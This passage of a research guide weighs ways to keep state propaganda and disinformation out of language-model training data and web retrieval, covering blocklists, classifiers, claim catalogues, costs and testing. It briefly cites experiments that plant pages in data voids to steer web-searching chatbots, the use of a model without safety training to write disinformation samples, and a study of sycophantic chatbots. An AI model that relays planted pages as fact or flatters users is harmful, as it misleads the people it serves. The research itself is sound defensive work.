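Linguists distinguish between using words and mentioning them, but many filters can't tell the two apart. This affects the denial in the worked example, as well as reports that quote a slur to condemn it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example of someone who repeats an insult while reporting that they deleted the comment containing it. A filter that removes text like this also removes some of the best evidence against the original claim.

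In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by training a classifier to label pages that promote harm separately from pages that only discuss it. Most of its false positives were still pages that reported an incident without endorsing it. For sexual content, the classifier reached 92% precision and 88% recall. For "ideological harm", which includes health disinformation and political radicalisation, precision was 64% and recall was 57%, so a filter based on it would miss 43% of the harmful pages in that category, and 36% of the pages it removed would be removed by mistake.

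Even these figures may be too high. The researchers scored the classifier against labels from GPT-4o, which had found only 57% of the ideological harm in a smaller set that people had labelled.

### Smaller languages

Classifiers need labelled examples, and most of those are in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that recent guardrail models cover 17 or even 119 languages, but that much of their training data is machine-translated from English. Such data may not include the phrases and references that local propaganda uses.

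Translating a page into English before classifying it can help. For six of seven languages with little training data, *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that this worked better than asking a language model to judge the text. The experiment covered toxic language, however, and translation may lose hints that matter more in propaganda.

The number of people who speak a language is only a rough guide to how much data exists for it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found original misinformation data for Swahili, from a project about a particular election, but none for French.

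Weak filters matter more where state media supply much of the available text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. A source blocklist has an advantage here because a domain lookup works equally well in any language once someone has identified the sites. But blocking all state media could remove more than a sixth of the text in a Uyghur dataset.

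### Running costs

A domain lookup needs by far the least computation of these checks because it doesn't process the page's text. A word list requires searching the whole text, which ordinary processors can do quickly. Classifiers and embeddings require running a neural network over the text, usually on graphics chips.

O'Brien and colleagues calculated that building and running their biology filter took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. The filtering run used about 18% as much chip time as training, 2,880 chip-hours (80 chips for about a day and a half) compared with about 15,600. The 0.83% figure leaves out the word search on ordinary processors and any time the graphics chips spent waiting. However, several models can share one filtered dataset, and the proportion would probably fall for larger models.

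Embedding search can take even more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight chips to process 260 gigabytes of text that included only 1% of the main training data for Olmo 3. The smaller neural network that Silcock and colleagues used for news articles needed much less computation.

Developers can reduce the compute needed by starting with filters that use little of it. Gold and colleagues ordered their filters so that the early ones removed as much text as possible. The biology classifier had to check only the 8.4% of pages in the main training data that the word list had flagged.

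In retrieval, software checks only a few pages for each question, so the checks take little computation in total, but the user has to wait for them to finish. The software also has to download each page before it can analyse the full text.

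## Filtering by claim or narrative

A reworded or translated article can get past text matching, but it still makes the same claim. A narrative filter could therefore catch a Spanish forum post that shares no words with the Russian report it is based on.

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, such as "Russia has captured this village". A narrative is broader. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a recurring claim, stated or implied, that promotes a particular interpretation of the news. One of the paper's narratives is "The West is Russophobic". Its example article supports this narrative with real events, such as Carnegie Hall's cancellation of concerts by a Russian pianist. A filter for a narrative like this would therefore remove accurate statements as well as false ones.

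### The Volnoye claim, step by step

The Global Disinformation Index used a false report that Russia had taken the village of Volnoye in its retrieval test. The report illustrates what a narrative filter has to do.

A claim filter needs a written entry for each false claim. An entry might read, "Russian forces had taken control of Volnoye, in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region, by 19 July 2026." The entry needs the region because several Ukrainian villages share the name, and the date because Russia could capture the village later. It should also list other spellings, such as the Ukrainian "Vilne", and give the evidence against the claim.

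A person, rather than a language model, should write the blocklist's description of each narrative. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (Fraile-Hernández, Peñas and Giedemann, 2026) tested how well language models recognise narratives without training examples. Adding a human-written description to each narrative's title raised scores by an average of 1.5 percentage points on diplomats' tweets and 0.7 points on news articles. Descriptions written by language models lowered scores by about 4 points on the tweets and 2.7 on the articles, compared with using the title alone. Some of those descriptions had drifted into neighbouring narratives.

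To find text that expresses a blocklisted claim or narrative, software can divide pages into passages, convert each one into an embedding and look for passages similar to the blocklist entry. But a one-line claim may not look much like an article that makes it, so *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* has a language model write sample texts that promote the narrative and uses those for the search. The 2026 paper also tried a model without safety training, because an ordinary one might refuse to write disinformation.

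Searching for Volnoye's name in several spellings would find most of the relevant passages. The hardest to identify are those that only imply the village was captured, such as a post telling its residents how to apply for Russian passports. Implied claims were also the main difficulty in *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026).

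Filtering by claim requires deciding how each passage treats the claim. The first version below comes from Russian state media, as quoted by the Global Disinformation Index. The other two are invented.

| Version | Wording | What it does | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media | "units of the Russian Yug battlegroup liberated the village of Volnoye", the defence ministry said | Asserts | Remove, label or answer |
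| Neutral report | Russia's defence ministry says it has captured Volnoye, but no independent source has confirmed this | Reports | Keep |
| Debunk | Russia has not captured Volnoye, despite its defence ministry's statement | Rebuts | Keep |

All three versions mention the ministry, so a classifier that treats every attributed statement as neutral reporting would keep the state media version. A better test is whether a reader with no other information would conclude that Russia held the village. By that test, a newspaper that repeated the ministry's statement without a caveat would also be asserting the claim. Reviewers may well disagree about such cases.

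The classifier also needs enough context. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) splits articles into passages of at most 100 words. Passages of this length work well for finding a story, but the sentence saying that a claim is unconfirmed may be in the next passage. Software should therefore search by passage but classify the whole article.

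Removing the state media version makes sense for training data, but in retrieval it could leave the model with no pages about Volnoye. The developer can instead label the page as unconfirmed, or give the model the evidence from the entry so that it can answer the claim. A source blocklist can't do this because it contains no information about what happened in the village.

Errors build up over these steps. If the search finds 85% of the passages that assert the claim and the classifier recognises 80% of those, the filter catches only 68% of the total.

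### Catalogues and claim matching

A developer can license some entries instead of writing them all. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* describes a catalogue of false claims that the company licenses to technology companies and to defence and intelligence professionals. Its researchers compile the entries with help from machine learning and record where each claim came from and how it spread. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2026), a directory of public-interest technology, the catalogue had more than 42,000 examples of claims in circulation as of March 2026, each with an address, a date and an excerpt. These examples could help a developer find other passages that make the same claims.

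NewsGuard found in tests that leading chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% of the time when asked in English. A developer should therefore test a narrative filter in every language its users speak.

Fact-checkers use a related tool called claim matching. False claims often come back after being debunked, so the software searches for an existing fact-check of the claim in a new social media post. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) organised a competition for such systems, *SemEval-2025 Task 7*. In one part, the post and the fact-check could be in different languages.

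An advantage of claim matching is that a person has already ruled on the claim. But a match shows only that the post and the fact-check are about the same thing. A post that mocks the Volnoye report could match as well as one that presents it as true, so the developer still needs a way to tell them apart.

Narrative classifiers work from a fixed list of storylines. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a benchmark on climate claims, the baseline model receives a claim and a list of codes for disinformation narratives. It returns every code that applies, or a separate code if it finds no disinformation. The classifier has no code for a new narrative that isn't on the list.

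### How well classifiers recognise narratives

The most detailed public results come from the competition that Piskorski and colleagues ran. It used news articles in five languages about climate change and the war in Ukraine. Annotators labelled each article with every detailed narrative it contained, and 28 teams submitted systems to assign the same labels.

The organisers scored each article with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. If an article has three correct labels and a system assigns two, one of them correct, precision is 50%, recall is 33% and F1 is 0.40. The best English system averaged only slightly more than 0.40.

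| Language | Best F1 | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.438 | 0.388 |
| Bulgarian | 0.460 | 0.642 |
| Portuguese | 0.480 | 0.385 |
| Russian | 0.518 | 0.415 |
| Hindi | 0.535 | 0.379 |

In the last column, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. All five figures are below the recommended minimum of 0.667, although curators reviewed the labels afterwards. If trained people often disagree about which narratives an article contains, software's low scores may be partly due to unclear categories.

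A system that did well in one language could do poorly in another. The system that won in Hindi scored 0.033 in Russian and 0.026 in Portuguese. The best average among systems entered in all five languages was 0.435.

Fraile-Hernández and colleagues later ran four language models on the English articles without training them for the task. Their best method scored 0.400, which would have placed fourth in the competition. It ran each model five times and accepted a label only if a majority of the 20 runs produced it. Accepting every label that any run produced cut the score to 0.196. For the broader narratives, such as "Russia is the victim", the majority method scored 0.509.

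They also tested the models on tweets by Chinese, Russian, American and EU diplomats, with at most six possible narratives per tweet. Their best system scored 0.62 in English and 0.65 in Spanish. Some tweets were hard for every model. Of 562 tweets that contained a narrative, the models classified 26 correctly in fewer than a tenth of attempts.

Fraile-Hernández and colleagues chose their models in March 2025, and the largest had 78 billion parameters. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, but unclear categories would still limit their scores.

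These scores are too low to justify deleting pages automatically on a narrative classifier's decision alone. But they may make filtering look harder than it is. A developer who wants to exclude every narrative on a list only needs to know whether an article contains any of them, not which ones. In the Telegram study, agreement was 0.626 on which narrative a message contained but 0.887 on whether it contained any of them.

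In another respect the scores are too optimistic. Piskorski and colleagues ranked articles for relevance and persuasive language, then reviewed them by hand to select those likely to contain the narratives. Such articles are much rarer in an ordinary crawl. Suppose 100 pages in a million promote a narrative, and a filter catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would remove about 1,000 other pages, so its precision would be only about 7%. A filter for Volnoye should do better, because few unrelated pages mention the village.

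Even a perfect classifier could remove material that a developer wants to keep. The competition's categories include "Criticism of climate policies" and "Overpraising the West", which cover ordinary political opinions. Piskorski and colleagues designed the categories for studying the news, and say the categories reflect the interests of media analysts in Western institutions. A developer who used them as a removal list would delete one side of many legitimate debates.

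### Misleading stories from reliable sources

The main argument for filtering by narrative is that misleading stories also spread through reputable publishers, which a source blocklist would leave in place.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, used experiments on 18,725 people, crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the researchers concluded that unflagged content that encouraged scepticism had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation.

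One of the unflagged articles, from the *Chicago Tribune*, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination and that health officials were investigating. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, according to *Study*, a report from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP. The article had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

NewsGuard rates the *Chicago Tribune* highly, so a blocklist based on its scores would have kept the article. A filter for false claims would have kept it too, because the doctor had died and officials were investigating. Only a filter for a broader narrative, such as "COVID vaccines are deadly", might have caught it, and that filter would have removed accurate news. The study is therefore strong evidence that source blocklists miss influential material, but weaker evidence that developers should remove that material.

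In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues studied how people use such articles. They collected news links that a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter users posted between May 2018 and November 2021. They then identified mainstream articles that were unusually likely to be shared by users who also shared fake news, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets.

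Software reduced the text to simple statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". The researchers took statements that recurred in fake news, or that appeared in claims fact-checkers had rated false, and counted how often those statements also appeared in the mainstream articles.

| | Shared alongside fake news | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially misleading narratives per article | 0.94 | 0.58 |
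| Share of all narratives in the article | 2.2% | 1.3% |

The articles shared alongside fake news still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing such a narrative after the researchers adjusted for their audiences' political leanings. One example was a *Washington Post* headline that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was true, but most Americans were vaccinated by then, and a vaccinated person's risk could still be much lower than an unvaccinated person's.

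The 0.58 figure also shows how often such a filter would flag ordinary news. The researchers treat it as background noise because their method picks up phrases that both reliable and unreliable outlets use. They stress that a phrase on the list isn't necessarily false. A developer who removed every article containing a listed phrase would lose a lot of mainstream journalism.

Both studies are about social media, where the harm depends on how many people see an article and what they say when they share it. A training set has no equivalent of 50 million views, though a widely reprinted article may appear in it many times. In retrieval, a leading question could do similar harm by bringing up an accurate article without the context it needs.

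Hanley and colleagues studied news sites instead. They collected 29 million English-language articles from 4,076 sites between January 2022 and July 2023, and sorted the sites mainly by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Software grouped the articles into about 146,000 stories. An algorithm then used the order and timing of publication to estimate which sites had picked up stories from which others.

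| Stories | Reliable sites: share from unreliable sites | Mixed sites: share from unreliable sites | Unreliable sites: share from other unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 10% | 13% | 27% |
| Stories that unreliable sites covered most | 44% | 53% | 75% |
| Anti-Ukraine stories | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Anti-vaccine stories | 51% | 66% | 81% |

The percentages are shares of the stories that a group of sites picked up from elsewhere, not of everything the group published. Stories also moved the other way. Of the stories that unreliable sites picked up, 32% came from reliable sites and 41% from mixed ones.

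A blocklist of all the unreliable sites would therefore leave many of these stories in the data. But the algorithm assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site, and publishing later doesn't prove copying. Reliable sites may also have added corrections and context, and the results don't show how many of their versions were misleading.

### New claims, denials and changing facts

Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports NewsGuard's argument that blocking the Pravda sites would leave the same falsehoods on the sites they copy. A claim filter could catch the falsehoods in both places, but only after someone has entered the claim, and every new story needs a new entry.

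One response is to find new claims faster. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, NewsGuard flags high-risk claims before any public report or fact-check 73% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how many claims NewsGuard never finds. Software can also look for new stories without a list. In the last week of their study, Hanley and colleagues found a story that some batches of Pfizer's vaccine were placebos. Unreliable sites ran 14 articles on it for every one on a reliable site. Such a ratio doesn't prove a story false, but reviewers can use it to decide which stories to check.

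A developer could also write broader entries. An entry for any Russian claim to have captured a Ukrainian village would catch a new false claim on the day it appeared. It would also catch true claims, so it would be suitable for labeling pages but not for removing them.

Like text matching, a narrative filter can catch text that denies a false claim. In Hanley and colleagues' network of anti-vaccine stories, the reliable site that appeared most influenced by other sites was `sciencebasedmedicine.org`, a blog that criticises medical pseudoscience. The software had picked up the anti-vaccine claims that the blog often quotes. Histories of a war or an epidemic also have to describe the falsehoods that people believed at the time. A model trained without this text might not recognise a false claim when a user repeats it.

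The usual suggestion is to use a classifier to separate pages that assert a false claim from pages that deny it. The classifier will make mistakes, so the developer should keep pages that are hard to classify, particularly on subjects where few debunks exist. Keeping one more copy of a common falsehood probably does less harm than deleting the only page that corrects it.

A false claim can also become true. If Russia captures Volnoye next year, a filter with an undated entry for that claim would start removing accurate news. Dating entries and reviewing them regularly reduces this risk, and labels are easier to correct than deletions. Some claims should never go into a catalogue, because nobody can establish whether they are true. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) found many such claims in most of the claim datasets it examined. Developers should check for them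 before training a classifier on such data.

### Who decides what is false

A publisher's rating depends partly on its working practices, such as whether it corrects errors. A claim filter requires someone to rule that a particular statement is false, which many people find harder to accept. If the ruling is wrong, the filter may remove a true statement from every site that makes it, while a mistaken entry on a source blocklist leaves other publishers' versions in place.

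*The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (Heuer, 2025) surveyed 34 misinformation experts about 11 possible measures. Deleting misinformation was the most controversial. More than two-thirds of the experts supported helping people find information about claims and trace their sources. The survey was small and wasn't about AI training, but it gives developers some reason to label or answer misinformation rather than remove it.

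The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, reported that Microsoft had bought NewsGuard's catalogue for its Bing chatbot, and objected that it was unclear how NewsGuard decides what counts as disinformation. NewsGuard says its data is transparently sourced but its process is proprietary. A customer may therefore be able to check the evidence for an entry without knowing why NewsGuard chose that claim over another.

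Publisher ratings are disputed too. The Star News Network's *Newsguard Wants to Empower AI Censorship* (2026), which republished a Breitbart article, complains that NewsGuard rates Chinese state media as more reliable than some conservative American outlets. One of NewsGuard's criteria is whether a site publishes false content, so its ratings also rest on judgements about particular claims. The judgements in a catalogue of claims are easier to challenge, because a critic can dispute a single entry with evidence.

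A developer can also make fewer and narrower rulings. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) proposes a model for selecting false claims by the real-world harm they cause. This would keep a catalogue short and give a reason for each entry, though someone would still have to decide that each claim was false. For Volnoye, the developer could avoid that decision by saying only that no independent source had confirmed the capture. That statement is easier to defend and is enough for a label or an answer.

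Having a language model judge the claims doesn't solve the problem, because its verdict depends on the evidence it receives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims, using original and altered evidence. Misleading edits cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, from 80% to 17% in English, and the losses were larger in languages with less training data. Stronger models may be harder to mislead, but in a data void like the one around Volnoye, most of the evidence they can find comes from the government that made the claim.

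## Choosing a combination and testing it

Source, content and narrative filters miss different pages, so developers will usually need a combination. In the table, "M" marks a cell based at least partly on a measurement. The other cells are based on reasoning alone.

| | Source blocklist | Content filter | Narrative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known sites | Nearly complete (M) | Partial, because many pages on a listed site look harmless | Partial, because no catalogue has every claim |
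| Coverage of copies elsewhere | Low, about 12% in one estimate (M) | High for close copies, near zero for reworded ones if the filter matches words (M) | Can include rewrites and translations, but classifiers make many mistakes (M) |
| Over-blocking | Low on single-purpose sites, high on mixed ones (M) | Often high when the unwanted material is rare (M) | Low for a specific claim, high for a broad storyline |
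| Delay | Two weeks to over a year after a site opens, in known cases (M) | None for a trained classifier; matching needs a copy of the article first | Lasts until somebody writes an entry for the claim |
| Cost | Very little computing (M), but steady research | Under 1% of training computation in one case (M) | Neural networks, plus people to write and review entries |
| Ease of explaining a decision | Easy, if the list records its reasons | Easy for a matching passage, hard for a classifier's score | Easy for one claim with evidence, hard for a storyline |

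Some of these measurements are weak. The "nearly complete" result comes from 34 answers by one model, and the 12% figure is an estimate based on page addresses. The measurements also cover different languages and kinds of material, so developers still need to test filters on their own data.

### When unwanted pages are rare

Suppose 1,000 of a million pages are unwanted, and 12% of those are on listed domains, the share that Waight and colleagues found on known government and news sites. A blocklist would then catch 120 of the unwanted pages and miss 880.

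A classifier that reads every page can catch many more unwanted pages. With 98% recall, it finds 980 of the 1,000. But if it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 other pages, it also removes 9,990 of those. Only 980 of the 10,970 removed pages are then unwanted, so precision is about 9%. It is this low because there are 999 ordinary pages for every unwanted one.

Even these rates are optimistic. The 98% comes from a biology word list that O'Brien and colleagues tested mainly on scientific papers, and the 1% is an assumption. Their list flagged 8.42% of their main training data. At that rate, a filter would remove about 84,000 of the million pages to catch the same 980, a precision of about 1%.

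Running the classifier only on pages flagged by a check that uses less compute can reduce the mistakes. A text match flags any page that shares long passages with an article from a listed site. A link check flags a whole site, such as one that gets many of its links from link schemes, which are sites that exist to raise other sites' search rank. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) identifies link schemes by looking for sites that link disproportionately to unreliable news domains.

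Assume that these checks together flag 80% of the unwanted pages (800) and 1% of the others (9,990). About one flagged page in 13 is then unwanted, instead of one in 1,000. If the classifier keeps the same error rates on the flagged pages, the results are:

| Filter | Unwanted pages removed | Other pages removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every page | 980 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Classifier on flagged pages only | 784 | 100 | 89% |

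The second design misses 196 more unwanted pages than the first but wrongly removes about 9,900 fewer. It also makes human review practical. At a minute per page, one person could check all 884 of its removals in about 15 hours, compared with 183 hours for the first design's 10,970.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the quick initial checks flag 80% of the unwanted pages. The classifier runs only on flagged pages, so if many copies are translations or rewrites and the checks flag only 40%, coverage falls to 39%.

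The second is that the classifier makes no more mistakes on flagged pages than on others. This is doubtful, because both stages could wrongly catch an article that quotes RT at length to criticise it. If the classifier wrongly removes 10% of the ordinary flagged pages, precision falls from 89% to 44%. The biology classifier removed more than half of the flagged pages in the final stage of training, and nobody measured how many of those removals were mistakes.

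Adding the source blocklist to this two-stage filter raises the number of unwanted pages caught from 784 to only about 810, if the two miss pages independently. But if 90% of the unwanted pages were on listed domains, the list alone would catch 900 and the two-stage filter would add about 78. A developer should therefore estimate the share of unwanted pages on listed domains before paying for a classifier. For the Pravda network's own pages, that share may be close to 100%.

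### Looking for missed pages and mistakes

Searching the filtered dataset for distinctive sentences from articles on listed sites can reveal missed copies. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes software that finds exact passages in collections of around a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Search time doesn't grow with the size of the collection. The researchers offer a public web interface for the collections they have indexed.

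An exact search misses a passage if a single word has changed, so searching for several short passages from each article works better than searching for one long one. The developer should avoid passages that quote officials, because independent reports contain the same quotations. A person then has to read the matching pages on unlisted sites to separate reprints from criticism. The number of reprints found is a minimum, since the search misses rewrites and translations.

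To find mistakes, reviewers need a sample of removed pages weighted by how much text each page would have supplied. Software can repeatedly pick a random token from all the removed text and show a reviewer the page that contains it. A page of 5,000 tokens is then ten times as likely to appear as a page of 500. Mixing in some pages that the filter kept, without saying which are which, stops reviewers from assuming that every page they see is bad.

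A filter may still make mistakes even if reviewers find none in a sample of pages. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* pages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for an error rate of 1% and 300 pages. Finding no errors in 300 pages therefore puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit after finding no errors is about 3 divided by the number of pages. If reviewers find 15 errors in 300 pages, the estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

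Random samples are much less useful for measuring coverage. In the worked example, 300 random pages would contain no unwanted ones about 74% of the time even without a filter. A better test uses unwanted pages found by another method and not used to build the filter. If 60 of 200 such pages get through, coverage is about 70%, give or take six percentage points. The true figure may be lower, because pages that researchers can find easily may also be easier for a filter to catch.

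A developer who has trained a base model can also repeat DFRLab's test with the opening sentences of unwanted articles, though only a positive result is conclusive.

### Comparing answers with and without the list

A retrieval test should ask the same questions with the list on and off and compare the answers, because a list can remove sites from the search results without changing what the model concludes, as may have happened in the Global Disinformation Index's test of 191 sites. Both versions should run on the same day, so that changes in the search results aren't mistaken for effects of the list. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* that on average only about 36% of the addresses Google returned for a query still appeared five months later.

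The Global Disinformation Index sorted Mistral's answers about Volnoye into four groups that would also suit a test like this:

1. The answer doesn't repeat the claim.
2. It repeats the claim with a specific warning.
3. It attributes the claim to a source without judging it.
4. It presents the claim as true.

A list that moves answers from the fourth group to the second has helped, even if the claim appears just as often. The people who sort the answers shouldn't know which ones came from the filtered search. They should also record which sites the model searched, opened and cited, since this can show why an answer changed.

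The test should also include ordinary questions on subjects such as local history or consumer products. If the answers to these questions get worse when the blocklist is on, it is probably removing useful pages.

### Lower ranking and source labels

Search software can move a page down the results instead of removing it. Carragher, Williams and Carley simulated doing this by ignoring links from link schemes. The method still depends on judgements about publishers, because it uses a list of unreliable sites to identify the schemes. Among 3,211 news sites, predicted search traffic fell by 35% for unreliable sites and 11% for reliable ones. On a map of 93.9 million domains, PageRank, a score based on the number and quality of links to a site, fell by 10% for unreliable sites and 2% for reliable ones.

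These are simulations, and no search engine tried the method on real users. Ranking unreliable pages lower would also do little in a data void, where they have no competition. A chatbot that reads the first ten results may read a page in ninth place as closely as the one in first.

A developer can also keep a page and tell the model how reliable its source is. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how models use such ratings. They gave each model a claim and evidence with high or low trust ratings, then swapped the ratings without changing the evidence. The model's confidence and its requests for more evidence each changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons.

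The swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, and up to 50% from a model that other researchers trained for fact-checking. Many of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which can be a reasonable response to a poor source. But in the main test, 13% to 40% of the changes were complete reversals. In one case, raising the rating of a single Facebook page turned "supports" into "refutes". Telling models to judge claims by the evidence made changes more common in 14 of 15 cases, though largely because the instruction also told them not to commit themselves on low-trust evidence alone.

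Wrong reliability labels can lead to wrong answers, and the risk varies by model. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer and described its source as either 20% or 90% reliable. The higher figure raised the rate at which Google's Gemma adopted the wrong answer from 1.3% to 58.6%. The rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3% for Claude, and only from 7.4% to 9.6% for GPT-5.4. Developers should therefore repeat the label test whenever they change models.

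Reprints can also outweigh a label. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from invented sources. Most models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But when they showed the models the same social media information twice, all the models favoured it over the government's version, even though the repetition added no new source. Telling models to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Further training reduced the effect by up to 79.2% in one small model.

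Retrieval software should therefore group near-identical pages and present them to the model as one source. Otherwise, four reprints of an RT article could outweigh one accurate report. Schuster and colleagues caution that removing duplicates is much harder with real web pages than it would be in their experiment.

Labels for human readers have modest effects. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research reporting that warnings on disputed content make people less likely to believe or share it. But when only some items have warnings, people find the others more credible, so a chatbot that labels a few listed sites could make an unlisted mirror look more trustworthy.

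*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people. Explicit warnings that a chatbot tends to flatter reduced trust in it but had little effect on whether people followed its advice. The labels described the chatbot, not its sources, so the result is only indirect evidence about source labels.

Google tried labelling some data voids by placing a warning above search results when its systems had little confidence in their quality. Robertson and colleagues ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, and about 0.02% produced this warning in October 2023. The researchers' own classifier found 29 to 58 times as many queries with similarly poor results. The warnings were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the searches about every four hours, an average of 3.2% of the queries that had shown a warning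 no longer showed one in the next round.

### Attribution and added pages

Models can name the source of a disputed claim and state whether anyone has confirmed it, but they often don't do this unprompted. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published test pages on subjects with little reliable coverage. Chatbots gave a warning in only 26.8% of the cases where they used or cited these pages. This figure doesn't measure how much a warning changes what readers believe.

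Adding reliable pages addresses the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues blame for many references to Kremlin-linked sites. In an experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, four older models answered 720 questions about disputed territories. The researchers compared the English answers with Wikipedia:

| Pages the model could search | Agreement rose | No clear change | Agreement fell |
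|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 of 8 settings | 1 | 0 |
| State media | 2 of 16 settings | 6 | 8 |

Wikipedia had an advantage because the answers were also graded against it. The state media result is more informative, and suggests that searching only sources with a stake in the subject can be worse than not searching.

Searching all the rival governments' media together made answers more consistent across languages than searching one government's media at a time, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Combining sources with opposing interests is therefore a poor substitute for using an independent source.

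A developer can also give the model the correction directly. In NewsGuard's experiment, software checked whether the user's question or the model's answer matched an entry in a catalogue of known false claims. If so, the model received NewsGuard's evidence against the claim. The system also used ratings of 35,000 publishers to keep out unreliable sources. It got a perfect score, but on only 30 prompts, so its true failure rate could still be about 10%. The test also doesn't show how the system would handle a claim that isn't in the catalogue.

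### Keeping the list current

Every entry needs a review date, when a person should check whether the site still exists, still has the same operator and still publishes the unwanted material. Entries shouldn't lapse automatically, because an operator could leave a site dormant until its entry expired. The entries that remove the most text should be reviewed most often.

Ratings can also change while a site stays the same. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* uses ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of government influence over news outlets. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The dataset has about 9 million English pages from American outlets that now count as controlled, none of which did under the previous year's ratings. A blocklist of controlled outlets without rating dates would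 remove all those pages, including articles published while the agency was rated independent.

A publisher can appeal only if it can find out that it is on the list. The developer should offer a page where anyone can look up a domain and see why it was listed. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal by a fixed deadline. The developer should also take responsibility for entries it takes from other lists, unlike the Dutch providers and regulators, who passed complaints along without anyone replying.

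A successful appeal can restore a site to web search the same day, but the site's text can return to training data only when the developer trains another model. The developer should therefore settle outstanding appeals before each training run.

A public change log lists every addition, removal and successful appeal, with the date and reason for each. The operator of a blocked site may see the entry and move to a new address, but could also discover the block without the log by asking the chatbot about the site's articles. If a licence forbids publishing the entries, the developer can still publish how many changed and why.

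Without a log, outsiders have to guess what has changed. When Robertson and colleagues ran their third round of searches in September 2024, Google's low-quality warnings had disappeared, although the results were about as poor as before. The researchers concluded that Google had probably dropped the warnings.

### A large pretraining crawl

For a large crawl, a developer should apply a dated source blocklist first, then text matching, and then a classifier on the matching pages. The blocklist takes almost no compute and removes the known sites, while the later stages are meant to find reprints. Reporting the removals at each stage separately, as *FLUX* does for its address filters, makes it easier to find the stage that caused a mistake.

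Training data justifies the most checking in advance, because correcting a trained model is expensive. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release open models to be especially exposed, since they are more likely to rely on public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously. Narrative classifiers make too many mistakes to be used for deleting pages at this scale, but their labels could help people choose which pages to review.

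The developer should also measure what remains after filtering. Controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English-language crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. The last sharp rise happened mainly because independent outlets refused crawlers. State media of all kinds made up only about 0.2% of crawled pages in 2025, but the imbalance could matter on subjects that few other sites cover. A blocklist can reduce the controlled share, but restoring the missing independent reporting requires licences or other agreements.

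### A general chatbot

A general chatbot needs a short blocklist, updated daily, that applies to both searches and page visits. It should cover sites that exist mainly to publish the unwanted material, and known mirrors of those sites. Mixed sites, such as national newspapers and social platforms, should stay available because users ask about almost everything and blocking these sites would remove too many useful pages.

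Some unwanted claims will still get through on those sites, so the software should group reprints, and the model should name the source of a disputed claim and state whether it found independent confirmation. The developer can supply the evidence against false claims that keep coming back. If users ask what RT has said about a subject, the model can answer from an independent report about RT's coverage, without using a page from RT.

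Mistakes are easier to correct in web retrieval than in training, so the developer can add a suspicious new site to the list provisionally and review it within days. The developer should repeat the test with and without the list whenever the model, the search service or the list changes substantially.

### A small curated retrieval system

A system that answers questions from a few dozen sites should use an allowlist. People can review every site, and new mirrors stay out without anyone having to find them. Reviewers should also check individual sections of each site, because a trustworthy site may carry press releases or agency copy from a publisher the developer wants to exclude.

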